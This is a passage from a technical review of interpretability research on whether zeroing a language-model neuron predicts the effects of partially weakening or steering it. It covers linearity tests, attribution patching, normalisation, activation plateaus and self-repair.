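Stronger neurons were also mostly linear, however. In an appendix that repeats the count for the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, 95.7% were linear in BERT-base, 87.6% in BERT-large and 93.9% in Llama2-7B. In the earlier report, the 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients had an average correlation close to 0.99 within ±2 in all six models tested. So weakness can't be the whole explanation. But choosing neurons by gradient leaves out those with a slope near zero at their normal activation and a large effect when zeroed, and the proportional prediction is worst for those neurons.

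A straight curve can also look irregular when the neuron's effect is weak. In the earlier report, random Llama 2 neurons had lower correlations over narrow ranges than over wide ones, whereas curvature would produce the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that noise hid the very small effects. Some neurons that failed the test may therefore have had straight curves.

The range of shifts also fits some neurons badly. Activations in BERT-base average −0.04 and rarely go below −0.17. Zeroing a neuron with an activation of −0.1 takes a shift of 0.1, which is half of one step in the experiment, so rescaling it by any factor between 0 and 1 falls between two neighbouring measurements. The linearity test covers a distance 20 times as large in each direction, so for such a neuron it tests strong steering. A curve that is straight over the wide range is probably straight over the narrow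 one too, but the experiment has no data points there. The most active neurons in BERT-base, by contrast, reach almost 5, and a shift of −2 is far too small to ablate them.

### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

A high correlation is a weaker guarantee of straightness than it sounds. Suppose that shifting a neuron's activation by $c$ changes the probability of the right answer by

$$k\,(c + 0.3c^2)$$

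where $k$ is a small positive constant. Over the range from −2 to 2, the correlation between the shift and this change is just above 0.95, so the neuron counts as linear. If its activation is 2, zeroing it is a shift of −2, which lowers the probability by $0.8k$. Halving it is a shift of −1, which lowers the probability by $0.7k$. Halving therefore does 88% of the damage, not 50%. The curve even turns at a shift of about −1.7, so weakening the neuron beyond that point starts to undo the damage.

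If the curve bends the other way, with $-0.3c^2$ in the formula, zeroing has an effect of $3.2k$ and halving has an effect of $1.3k$, or 41% of the full effect. The best-fitting line has a slope of $k$ for both curves and predicts an effect of $2k$ for zeroing. That is 2.5 times the true effect for the first curve and less than two thirds of it for the second.

A correlation of 0.99 constrains the curve much more tightly. If the curve is a parabola over the same range, halving the activation produces between about 45% and 60% of the full effect. The figures for the steepest neurons therefore support the proportional prediction better than the headline shares do, at least for neurons with activations of up to about 2.

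Correlation also ignores steepness. A neuron that changes the probability by a millionth and one that changes it by a tenth can both have a correlation of 1. The share of linear neurons is therefore evidence about the shape of the curves, and only indirect evidence about which neurons matter most.

### A gradient with the wrong sign

Zhao and colleagues also compared each fitted slope with the ordinary gradient at the neuron's normal activation, which tests whether the effect of a tiny change predicts that of a larger one. The sizes agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the models, but the signs often didn't match. With signs included, the average correlation was −0.43.

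They found that multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation fixed most of the disagreement, and they named this rule NeurGrad. It raised the correlation from about −0.9 to above 0.99 in the two BERT models. The rule did less well in most of the larger models, with correlations of 0.81 in Llama2-7B, 0.73 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.59 in the Qwen model.

This correction should be unnecessary. If $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is $a$, adding $c$ to the activation changes the probability to $P(a+c)$. The slope of that curve at $c = 0$ is $P'(a)$, which is the gradient, whether $a is positive or negative. If the curve is nearly straight, its fitted slope must therefore be close to the gradient. The paper also equates the neuron empirical gradient with this derivative when it discusses linearity, which conflicts with the rule.

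The experiment may have shifted the size of each activation and kept its sign, which would fit the numbers. A positive shift would then push a negative activation further below zero. The new activation would be $\operatorname{sign}(a)(|a| + c)$, and by the chain rule the slope at $c = 0$ would be $\operatorname{sign}(a)\,P'(a)$, which is the NeurGrad formula. Most activations in BERT are slightly negative, so the correction would reverse most gradients there, which would explain uncorrected correlations near −0.9. In the Llama models, where positive and negative activations are both common, the uncorrected correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.30.

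If this explanation is right, positive shifts always strengthened a neuron and negative shifts always weakened it, which is closer to rescaling than a true additive shift is. The shares of linear neurons are the same either way, because reversing the direction of the shifts changes only the sign of a correlation. But the rule needs a direct check before it is used for truly additive shifts, such as those made in steering. The earlier report printed the rule with an additional minus sign, which the later paper dropped.

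Zhao and colleagues then used the corrected gradients to predict the effect of changing several neurons together. For each prompt, they picked between 1 and 4,096 random neurons, shifted each by up to 0.5 in the direction that should raise the probability of the right answer, and added up the predicted effects. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as they included more neurons, but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base and above 0.5 in Llama2-7B. Every shift was meant to make the right answer more likely, so the results don't show how well the method predicts the effect of removing neurons.

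### Predicting the largest change from the smallest

Attribution patching extrapolates further, from the local slope to the effect of replacing an activation completely. Researchers use it to avoid testing every neuron in turn. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Replacing them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs.

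The method needs two prompts, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country and one that asks for Beijing's. The researcher runs the model on both and saves every activation. A backward pass on the first prompt then gives the gradient of the output measure with respect to each activation. Finally, the researcher multiplies each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

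Here $a$ is the activation on the first prompt and $a'$ is the activation on the second. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every neuron.

Setting $a'$ to zero gives $-a\,\partial M/\partial a$ as the estimated effect of full ablation. By the chain rule this equals $-M'(1)$, the effect that zeroing would have if the response curve kept its full-strength slope down to $s = 0$. The accuracy of the estimate is therefore a direct test of how straight the curve is.

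The same idea appeared earlier in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Kramár and colleagues cite pruning papers from 2016 onwards that used similar formulas. The simplest such score is the absolute value of $a\,\partial M/\partial a$, with the training loss as the output measure $M$, and the engineer removes the units with the lowest scores. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Pruning needs only a rough ranking of the lowest-scoring units, since the engineer can measure the loss afterwards and retrain the network. An interpretability researcher usually wants to find the highest-scoring units, and often wants to know the sizes of the effects as well.

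Kramár and colleagues found two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and built a modified version, AtP\*, to address them. One is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each available token and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score barely change the weights.

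If a token's attention weight is 0.999, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.001. When a new key lowers the score by 10, the slope predicts that the weight will fall to 0.989, but it falls to 0.04. AtP\* avoids this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. MLP neurons affect attention weights indirectly, because their outputs feed into later attention heads. If such a head is saturated, the gradient can understate the neuron's effect in the same way. The AtP\* correction doesn't help here because it applies only when the queries or keys are what is being replaced.

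The other problem is that a neuron's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. The neuron affects the output directly through the vector it writes to the residual stream, and indirectly through later layers that respond to that vector. Suppose these effects are 1.00 and −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

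The proportional prediction can also fail when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, even if each effect is close to proportional. In the same example, halving the neuron might reduce the direct effect to 0.50 and the indirect effect to −0.45, rather than the proportional −0.475. The neuron's total contribution would still be 0.05, so halving it would leave the output unchanged, while zeroing it would remove the whole 0.05.

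AtP\* handles cancellation by estimating a neuron's effect once for each layer, with the gradients through that layer set to zero, and averaging the sizes of the estimates. If one of these layers causes the cancellation, one estimate leaves out its influence, and the neuron no longer looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that this change helped most in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as strong cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

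They measured the benefit by how many model runs it took to find the most important components when testing them in order of estimated effect. Across Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including replacing components in groups. Recomputing attention made it miss far fewer important queries and keys. Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. For neuron effects averaged over many prompts, they recommend the plain version, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

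These results concern rank order, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether the estimated sizes were right. They also replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of zeroing them, although they expect the findings to hold for zeroing too. They describe small components such as neurons as "more linear" than large ones such as whole layers, which fits the straight curves in the 2024 neuron experiments.

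### Learned features

The most detailed comparison of slopes with full ablations is for learned features, not neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each feature, called a latent, has an activation that varies with the input and a fixed direction, much like a neuron's write vector, so it can be zeroed or rescaled in the same way as a neuron. But a latent is usually inactive, and its training encourages it to stand for a single concept, so its response curve may differ in shape from a neuron's.

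In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied latents at one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed one latent at a time at every token after the first, on tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers, and recorded the change in the log probability of the right answer. They compared that change with two predictions. One multiplied the gradient on that prompt by the change in the latent's activation, as in attribution patching. The other came from a linear probe, which regressed the log probability on the latent's activation across prompts.

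Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance mainly because it used only the prompt's last token. When a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign.

If the local slope has the sign that full ablation implies in at least 91% of cases, then full ablation predicts the sign of the effect of a very slight weakening just as often. It is less informative about the levels in between, because the effect can have the same sign at both ends of the curve even if the curve crosses the intact value along the way.

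The size of the effect was harder to predict. Within tasks, the correlation between the gradient's prediction and the measured effect averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. A correlation of 0.6 means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the effects. So in the Gemma models, the slope at full strength predicted the direction of a full ablation's effect well but its size poorly.

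In one example from Gemma-2-9B, the gradient predicted the effects of zeroing two latents well. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one latent raised this to 0.403, and the gradient overestimated the change in log probability by only about 11%. Zeroing the other moved the model's activations four times as far but barely changed the answer, and the gradient predicted this small effect too. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

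### How accuracy falls as the push grows

Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token. They measured the effect per unit added and compared it with the gradient. When the amount added was a quarter of the latent's standard deviation, the effect had the predicted sign in all 380 combinations of latent and task tested, and the effect per unit was typically within 0.1% of the gradient.

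The larger pushes were tested on a different selection of 756 combinations. The table shows how often the sign was right, and how often the gradient picked out the latent with the strongest effect per unit of push. The second test covers 28 groups of latents, each from one model and task, and random guessing would succeed in about 3 of them.

| Size of push | Right sign | Strongest latent identified, out of 28 groups |
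|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99.6% | 27 |
| 5 standard deviations | 97.8% | 19 |
| 10 standard deviations | 94.2% | 17 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 95–98%, depending on the model | 16 |

The gradient identified the strongest latent in 10 groups with a push of twice the maximum activation, but in only 5 with a push of five times the maximum. Errors in size also grew with larger pushes. With a push equal to the maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size for 4% to 24% of the combinations, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it differed by that much for 65% to 74%.

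Zeroing a latent can't move the residual stream at any one token by more than the latent's maximum activation, so that maximum is a useful dividing line. Within the range that ablation can reach, the predicted sign of the effect was nearly always right and the size was usually within 50% of the prediction, but the predicted ranking of the strongest latents was unreliable. When steering goes beyond that range, neither slopes nor ablations are a good guide to the size of the effect.

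These figures probably flatter the gradient, because of how Guo and colleagues measured the effect. They pushed each latent both up and down by the same amount $\varepsilon$ and divided the difference between the two outputs by $2\varepsilon$. If $F(\varepsilon)$ is the output after a push of $\varepsilon$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\frac{F(\varepsilon) - F(-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon} \approx F'(0) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}F'''(0)$$

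The second derivative cancels out, so a curve that bends steadily in one direction passes the test perfectly. Take the humped curve $M(s) = s(1.5 - s)$, an extreme case. Zeroing the neuron gives 0 and doubling it gives −1. Half the difference is −0.5, which equals the slope at full strength. Yet zeroing lowers the output by 0.5, while the slope predicts a rise of 0.5. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover pushes in a single direction. Their ablation results don't have this problem, since zeroing changes an activation in only one direction, and the Gemma models were hard to predict in those results.

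### A neuron that works best in a narrow range

Neuron 3,428 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B (L18.3428), from the earlier "Austin" example, is a counterexample to extrapolating upwards from an ablation. Increases between 0.25 and 2 helped the right answer, but zeroing the neuron, large increases and large decreases all hurt it. The evidence is exploratory and comes from a project of about 20 hours.

That helpful range ends at a shift of about 2, which is also the largest shift Zhao and colleagues tested. A neuron like this could therefore pass their linearity test and still reverse its effect under the larger shifts common in steering.

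## How normalisation and thresholds bend the curve

Neuron L18.3428 helped the right answer at moderate strengths and hurt it at high ones, so something after the neuron must respond nonlinearly to its output. Normalisation and thresholds can both cause this. Every transformer layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so each further increase along a write vector has less effect than the last. Later layers also tend to respond little to small changes and sharply to larger ones, which creates thresholds. Both mechanisms affect amplification more than ablation, because zeroing a single neuron usually changes the stream only slightly.

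### Normalisation keeps direction and discards length

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula for layer normalisation, or LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the entries of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that stay the same for every input. Many recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. Multiplying $x$ by ten also multiplies $x - \mu$ and $\sigma$ by ten, so the result doesn't change. The input a layer receives therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream but not on its length.

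Suppose we add $t$ times a write vector $v$ to a stream $r$, and the two are at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new stream has length $\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$. Its component along $v$ is $t\lVert v\rVert$. The ratio of the component to the length is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and the write vector:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{t\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{t}{B}$$

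The relative displacement $g$ is defined as before. The budget $B = \lVert r\rVert/\lVert v\rVert$ is the activation at which the neuron's push would be as long as the stream. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a study of steering language models with single neurons, uses $\cos\theta$, which we call the alignment, to measure how far a push has turned the stream towards the write vector.

Each equal push raises the alignment by less than the one before. Four successive pushes, each half as long as the original stream, raise it from 0 to 0.45, then to 0.71, 0.83 and 0.89. In six models that Liu tested, the measured alignment stayed within about 0.02 of the value given by the formula.

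The right angle is usually a good assumption, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. It fails when the neuron is already very active, since the stream then contains a large multiple of its write vector. If the alignment starts at $c_0$, the formula becomes

$$\cos\theta = \frac{c_0 + g}{\sqrt{1 + 2c_0 g + g^2}}$$

Two of the neurons in Liu's study started at 0.24 and 0.36.

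Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. Raising one neuron's activation therefore shrinks the contributions of the layer's other neurons, and the total can't exceed a limit. Liu set four neurons in Gemma-3-4B to values as extreme as 80 and −80, and the alignment never passed 0.19. In these models, rescaling an activation doesn't change the stream by exactly $-(1-s)\,a\,v$, so the response curve can bend before the change reaches the stream.

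### Little bending between zero and full strength

For most neurons, this geometry hardly affects the comparison between halving and zeroing. Let $h$ be the length of the neuron's normal push divided by the length of the rest of the stream, with the two at right angles. At scale factor $s$, the alignment is $sh/\sqrt{1+s^2h^2}$. If $h$ is 0.04, halving the neuron removes 50.0% of the alignment that zeroing removes. If $h$ is 0.39, a starting alignment of 0.36, halving removes 47%. The proportional prediction fails badly only when the push is about as long as the rest of the stream. At $h = 1$, halving removes 37%.

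The proportional prediction does worse for neurons that act mainly by changing the stream's length. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes an "entropy neuron" with a very long write vector that hardly favours any token over another. Activating it lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else, and the model's predictions become less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found such neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, where they write mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the output.

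If such a neuron's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, normalisation multiplies the rest by $1/\sqrt{1+s^2h^2}$, which is about $1 - s^2h^2/2$ for small $h$. The shrinkage is then proportional to $s^2$, so halving the neuron's output removes three quarters of the shrinkage, more than the half that a proportional prediction gives. The real mechanism may be more complicated, since *Universal Neurons* also reports cases in which activating the entropy neuron made the model more confident.

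Baroni and colleagues tested the role of normalisation by replacing each LayerNorm in the GPT-2 models with a fixed linear operation, one at a time, and briefly retraining the model after each replacement. The loss rose only slightly. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest confidence neurons at their average activations raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

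They also measured the error from treating the stream's length as fixed, a common shortcut for estimating a component's direct effect on the output. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. Without LayerNorm, this error is necessarily zero. But attribution patching, applied to the whole residual stream before each layer, was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. Most of the curvature in that test must therefore come from something else, perhaps the MLPs or saturated attention. Normalisation can also make other components seem to compensate for an ablation, because removing an output at right angles to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, and normalisation then magnifies what remains.

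### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

Liu's main example is neuron 13,312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, found by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. Liu gave the model sums such as "3+4=" and added multiples of the neuron's write vector to the residual stream while the model wrote its answer. Liu then counted exact matches with the sum or the product to determine which operation the model had used.

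At low doses, the model kept adding. From an alignment of about 0.3 (a relative displacement of $g \approx 0.31$), it multiplied instead, giving "3 × 4 = 12". The output began to break down at an alignment of about 0.75 ($g \approx 1.1$), and Liu puts the point of collapse near 0.84 ($g \approx 1.5$). At an alignment of 0.9, the model did not give a product for any prompt.

The alignment formula has no jump at 0.3, so normalisation alone can't explain the abrupt change there. The threshold must come from the later layers and the way the model produces its answer. Exact matching makes the change look sharper, since a gradual shift in probabilities can flip an answer all at once.

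Neuron 347 of layer 25 in Qwen3-4B switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. It did so on all twelve test prompts, and even when the model was told to answer in English. The threshold depends on how much of the answer the researcher reads. At an alignment of 0.20, Chinese took 96 tokens to appear on at least half of the prompts. At 0.28 it appeared on the first token, and below about 0.18 it didn't appear at all. Near the collapse point the model still wrote in Chinese but became repetitive, so a test that only checked for Chinese characters would have counted the output as a success.

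The multiplication neuron behaves differently. No product appeared in the first six tokens at any of the thirteen doses, so a researcher who looked only at the next token would have seen no switch. Within the working range, the switch took eight tokens, and a larger dose didn't speed it up.

Few neurons work as switches like these two. For each, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets, and none switched the behaviour at any dose. The model still gave correct sums or fluent English. Searches, each covering 1,200 neurons, found none that reliably made the model answer in the data format JSON or sort numbers in descending order when asked for ascending order.

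### When ablation is the milder intervention

Suppose a neuron like the one for multiplication normally has an activation of 2 and a budget $B$ of 50. Zeroing it changes the stream by $g = 2/50 = 0.04$, while switching the behaviour takes $g \approx 0.31$, or an activation of about 16 in size, eight times the normal one. Zeroing removes the whole activation but is the milder intervention, because it changes the activation by only 2. Amplifying the neuron enough to switch the behaviour changes the activation by about 14, so it moves the stream about seven times as far.

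The sign of the neuron's normal activation also matters. For both the multiplication and the language neuron, Liu found the working range when pushing against the write vector, by making the activation strongly negative. If the invented neuron's normal activation is −2, amplifying it by a factor of eight reaches the switch, and zeroing it moves the stream away from the switch. If its normal activation is 2, zeroing it moves the stream towards the switch, but only about a ninth of the distance. Either way, a null result from ablation gives almost no information about the switch.

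Liu draws a similar conclusion about another study whose ablation and steering results differed, describing the ablation as a small dose and the strong steering as one past the collapse point. But ablation isn't always a small dose. If a starting alignment of 0.36 comes entirely from the neuron's own push, zeroing the neuron gives $g = 0.36$, which is larger than the displacement that turned addition into multiplication. An experimenter can check this before intervening by computing $|a|/B$, the relative displacement that zeroing will cause.

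### How a switch can have almost no local slope

Liu ranked 61 neurons by local slope, using the gradient of the model's preference for the product over the sum. The multiplication neuron came last, with a slope of −0.08, which Liu treats as noise. It came first when the neurons were ranked by curvature.

Suppose the sum leads the product by 4 logits, and turning the stream to an alignment $c$ with the write vector reduces that lead by $45c^2$. The slope at $c = 0$ is zero, so a gradient measured there would predict no effect at any strength. An alignment of 0.04 reduces the lead by only 0.07, but one of 0.3 reduces it by 4.05, which is enough to reverse the answer. This can happen if the later layers barely respond to the write vector until it makes up a substantial part of their input.

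The gradient also missed the effect because Liu measured it for the next token, while the product appears about eight tokens into the answer. Liu therefore compared the total log probability of the whole product answer with that of the whole sum answer, without letting the model write freely. Pushing the neuron narrowed the gap from −3.5 to about −0.4, but the sum remained more probable at every dose. When the model wrote its own answer, it switched to the product at an alignment of 0.3. The push apparently changes the early tokens, which then make multiplication more likely in the later ones. Liu notes that answer length confounds the comparison, because products tend to have more digits than sums and longer answers have lower total probability.

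Curvature wasn't a general solution. Liu tried to predict thresholds with a quadratic formula like the invented one, but it overestimated the threshold of every neuron checked, partly because the fit averaged over pushes in both directions. In a scan of 200 neurons in two Qwen models, those with the highest curvature didn't switch the operation. Liu also tried to predict thresholds from responses to weak pushes, but neurons that could switch a behaviour responded much like random neurons from the same layers. If weak pushes can't identify these neurons, an ablation that displaces the stream equally little probably can't either.

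These results are consistent with the straight curves that Zhao and colleagues measured, because a curve that is nearly flat at first and steep later often looks straight over a short range. Extending that line to several times the neuron's normal activation would be a mistake.

### Where the output collapses

Liu also pushed 24 random neurons in each of eight models until the text degenerated into repetition or scrambled words. The collapse coefficient is the relative displacement $g$ at which this happened, averaged over the neurons.

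| Model family | Models tested | Collapse coefficient | Alignment at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 1.37–1.65 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Llama | 1 | 1.46 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 1 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Phi | 1 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Gemma | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In seven of the eight models, the text collapsed only when the push was longer than the stream. The eighth, Gemma-3-4B, collapsed at about the displacement that turned addition into multiplication in Llama. Liu argues that this is because nearly all the length of Gemma's stream lies along a single dimension. The rest of the stream is much shorter but carries most of the useful information, so a push that is small relative to the whole stream can overwhelm that part. Phi's stream is also fairly concentrated, yet Phi was as robust as the others, so only extreme concentration seems to matter.

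To test the theory, Liu predicted the alignment at collapse for new neurons before pushing them. The mean error was 0.14 overall, and about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of a model's layers. On Liu's figures, simply assuming collapse at $g = 1.5$ in every model except Gemma, and at 0.31 in Gemma, gives the same overall mean error. For fifteen new neurons, Liu also predicted whether any dose would control the behaviour without wrecking the text. Eleven of those predictions were right, but always answering yes would have got ten right, so this test is less informative than the first.

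The theory is much less informative about where a behaviour switches. Liu measured those thresholds but couldn't derive them from the weights, and considers this the main open problem. Liu also limits the claims to the write vectors of MLP neurons and to behaviours with a few distinct alternatives, such as adding or multiplying. The collapse coefficient must be measured for each new model family.

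The collapse has a firmer explanation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that adding ever larger multiples of a fixed vector to the stream at every token makes the model's next-token probabilities converge to the same values for every prompt. Later layers receive a normalised stream, so the amount they add stays bounded while the added vector keeps growing. After the final normalisation, only the direction of that vector remains.

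In tests on eleven models, the average loss on ordinary text rose with the square of the steering strength at first and levelled off at extreme strengths. The share of responses that showed the intended concept, such as joy, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of many individual words related to the concept rose and then fell as steering strength increased. The steering vectors came from comparing sets of texts, not from single neurons, but the proof applies equally to a write vector.

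Using the same list of steering strengths at every layer can lead to collapse. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering broke down at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where the stream was about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22. The paper attributes this to its strengths scaling with that length, which made the push 2.5 times as large. But if the push and the stream both grew by a factor of 2.5, $g$ didn't change, and the extra length alone can't explain the collapse. Layer 24's closeness to the output may matter more.

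### Flat regions around normal activations

Thresholds aren't limited to a few unusual neurons. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 Small in random directions near the start of the network, keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. A push at right angles to the stream would need $g = 0.84$ to turn it that far, whereas zeroing the neuron in the invented example turns it by about 2°.

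Heimersheim and Mendel measured the effect by KL divergence, which is always flat at first. Their comparison with randomly generated activations is more informative, because rotating those didn't produce the same long flat stretch. Later experiments instead measured the distance between the model's internal states. That distance normally grows in proportion to a small change, so a flat start is evidence of insensitivity.

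Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used such a distance to study the path between two prompts. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", they moved from one prompt's activations after the first layer to the other's in 50 steps. The output stayed almost constant, jumped near the middle and then levelled off again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to straight.

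Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened with training. Untrained models had nearly straight curves, so the flat regions come from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the flat regions in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Holding the attention outputs constant along the path made little difference, while holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat regions entirely. They repeated the experiment on Baroni and colleagues' version of the model without LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. Flat regions therefore don't require normalisation, although that model was trained with LayerNorm before it was removed.

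Each layer made the flat parts of the curve flatter and the jump steeper. The effect of a neuron in an early layer should therefore have sharper thresholds than the effect of one near the output, because it passes through more MLPs.

The size of push needed to change the output also depends on the push's direction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that the output changed sooner when they moved towards another real activation than when they moved in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim then developed a better random baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), and Heimersheim now thinks the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference. The flat regions don't depend on that comparison.

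Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a stricter test on six models, including Gemma-2-9B, where they did find flat regions. They rotated the stream towards directions that represent concepts, such as gender or wealth, and towards mixtures of two such directions. They had to rotate it further towards the mixtures to leave the flat region. Random directions showed no such difference, even when built from real activations. But their typical result implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts needs a push only about 5% longer.

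They interpret this as error correction, meaning that the network suppresses small accidental changes but stays responsive to meaningful ones. They acknowledge that the flat regions might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training. On either account, the length of a push alone doesn't predict its effect. By one measure, the most responsive directions in their experiments were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

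When zeroing a neuron leaves the stream well inside a flat region, halving it does too, and both effects are small. The proportional prediction's absolute error is then small, although a small effect can still matter for a particular answer. The prediction fails badly when zeroing moves the stream across a boundary and halving doesn't. If the boundary is at $g = 0.4$ and zeroing moves the stream by 0.6, halving moves it by 0.3 and may change almost nothing, while the proportional prediction is half of a large effect. Few single neurons move the stream that far, but removing several together can.

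## How other components compensate

Zeroing a component removes its output from the residual stream, so every later layer reads a different input and may change its own output. If the new outputs promote the same answer as the missing component, they offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair makes ablation a poor test of importance, because a component that contributes a lot can look dispensable. Whether it also makes full ablation a poor predictor of partial ablation depends on how the compensation grows as the component weakens.

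### Direct and total effects

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the correct token's logit, with later components held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the component is ablated and later components can change in response. In their example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair makes up the other 0.3.

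Self-repair can occur even if no other component takes over the lost function. Suppose a later component always cancels 70% of what an earlier one writes. If the earlier one adds $x$ to the logit, the later one adds $-0.7x$, and the net contribution is $0.3x$. Zeroing the earlier component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call the cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". Halving the earlier component halves both terms, so the logit falls by $0.15x$. Self-repair hides 70% of the direct effect in this example, but the effect of halving the component is still exactly half the effect of zeroing it, as the proportional prediction says it should be.

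More generally, let $d$ be the direct effect and $C(s)$ the compensation at scale factor $s$, with $C(1) = 0$. If the direct effect shrinks in proportion to the activation, the loss at $s$ is $(1-s)d - C(s)$. The proportional prediction is $(1-s)$ times the loss at zero, or $(1-s)(d - C(0))$. Subtracting the prediction from the actual loss leaves

$$(1-s)\,C(0) - C(s)$$

The error is therefore the difference between the compensation's proportional share and its actual size. The table shows this error for the head with a direct effect of 0.5, under three hypothetical patterns of compensation that all end at 0.3.

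| Drop in the logit when this share of the head is removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation grows in proportion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Compensation starts only after 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Compensation is complete by 50% | −0.025 | −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

If other components start compensating late as the head is turned down, halving the head does more damage than zeroing it. If they finish compensating early, halving the head improves the output, and full ablation predicts the wrong sign for that effect. A researcher who only zeroes the three heads can't tell them apart.

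A single MLP neuron could produce either of the bent patterns, at least in a model where $f$ turns negative matches into zero. If the neuron normally works against the answer, weakening the component that excites it can reduce its activation to zero but no further, which limits the compensation. If the neuron supports the answer but its activation is normally zero, it may stay at zero until the component has weakened by some minimum amount.

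### The Hydra effect and later work

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, in a task described below. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated for the missing one. They also found a form of erasure, in which late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours. They were surprised to see both effects even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so would be an obvious explanation for why a network learns backups.

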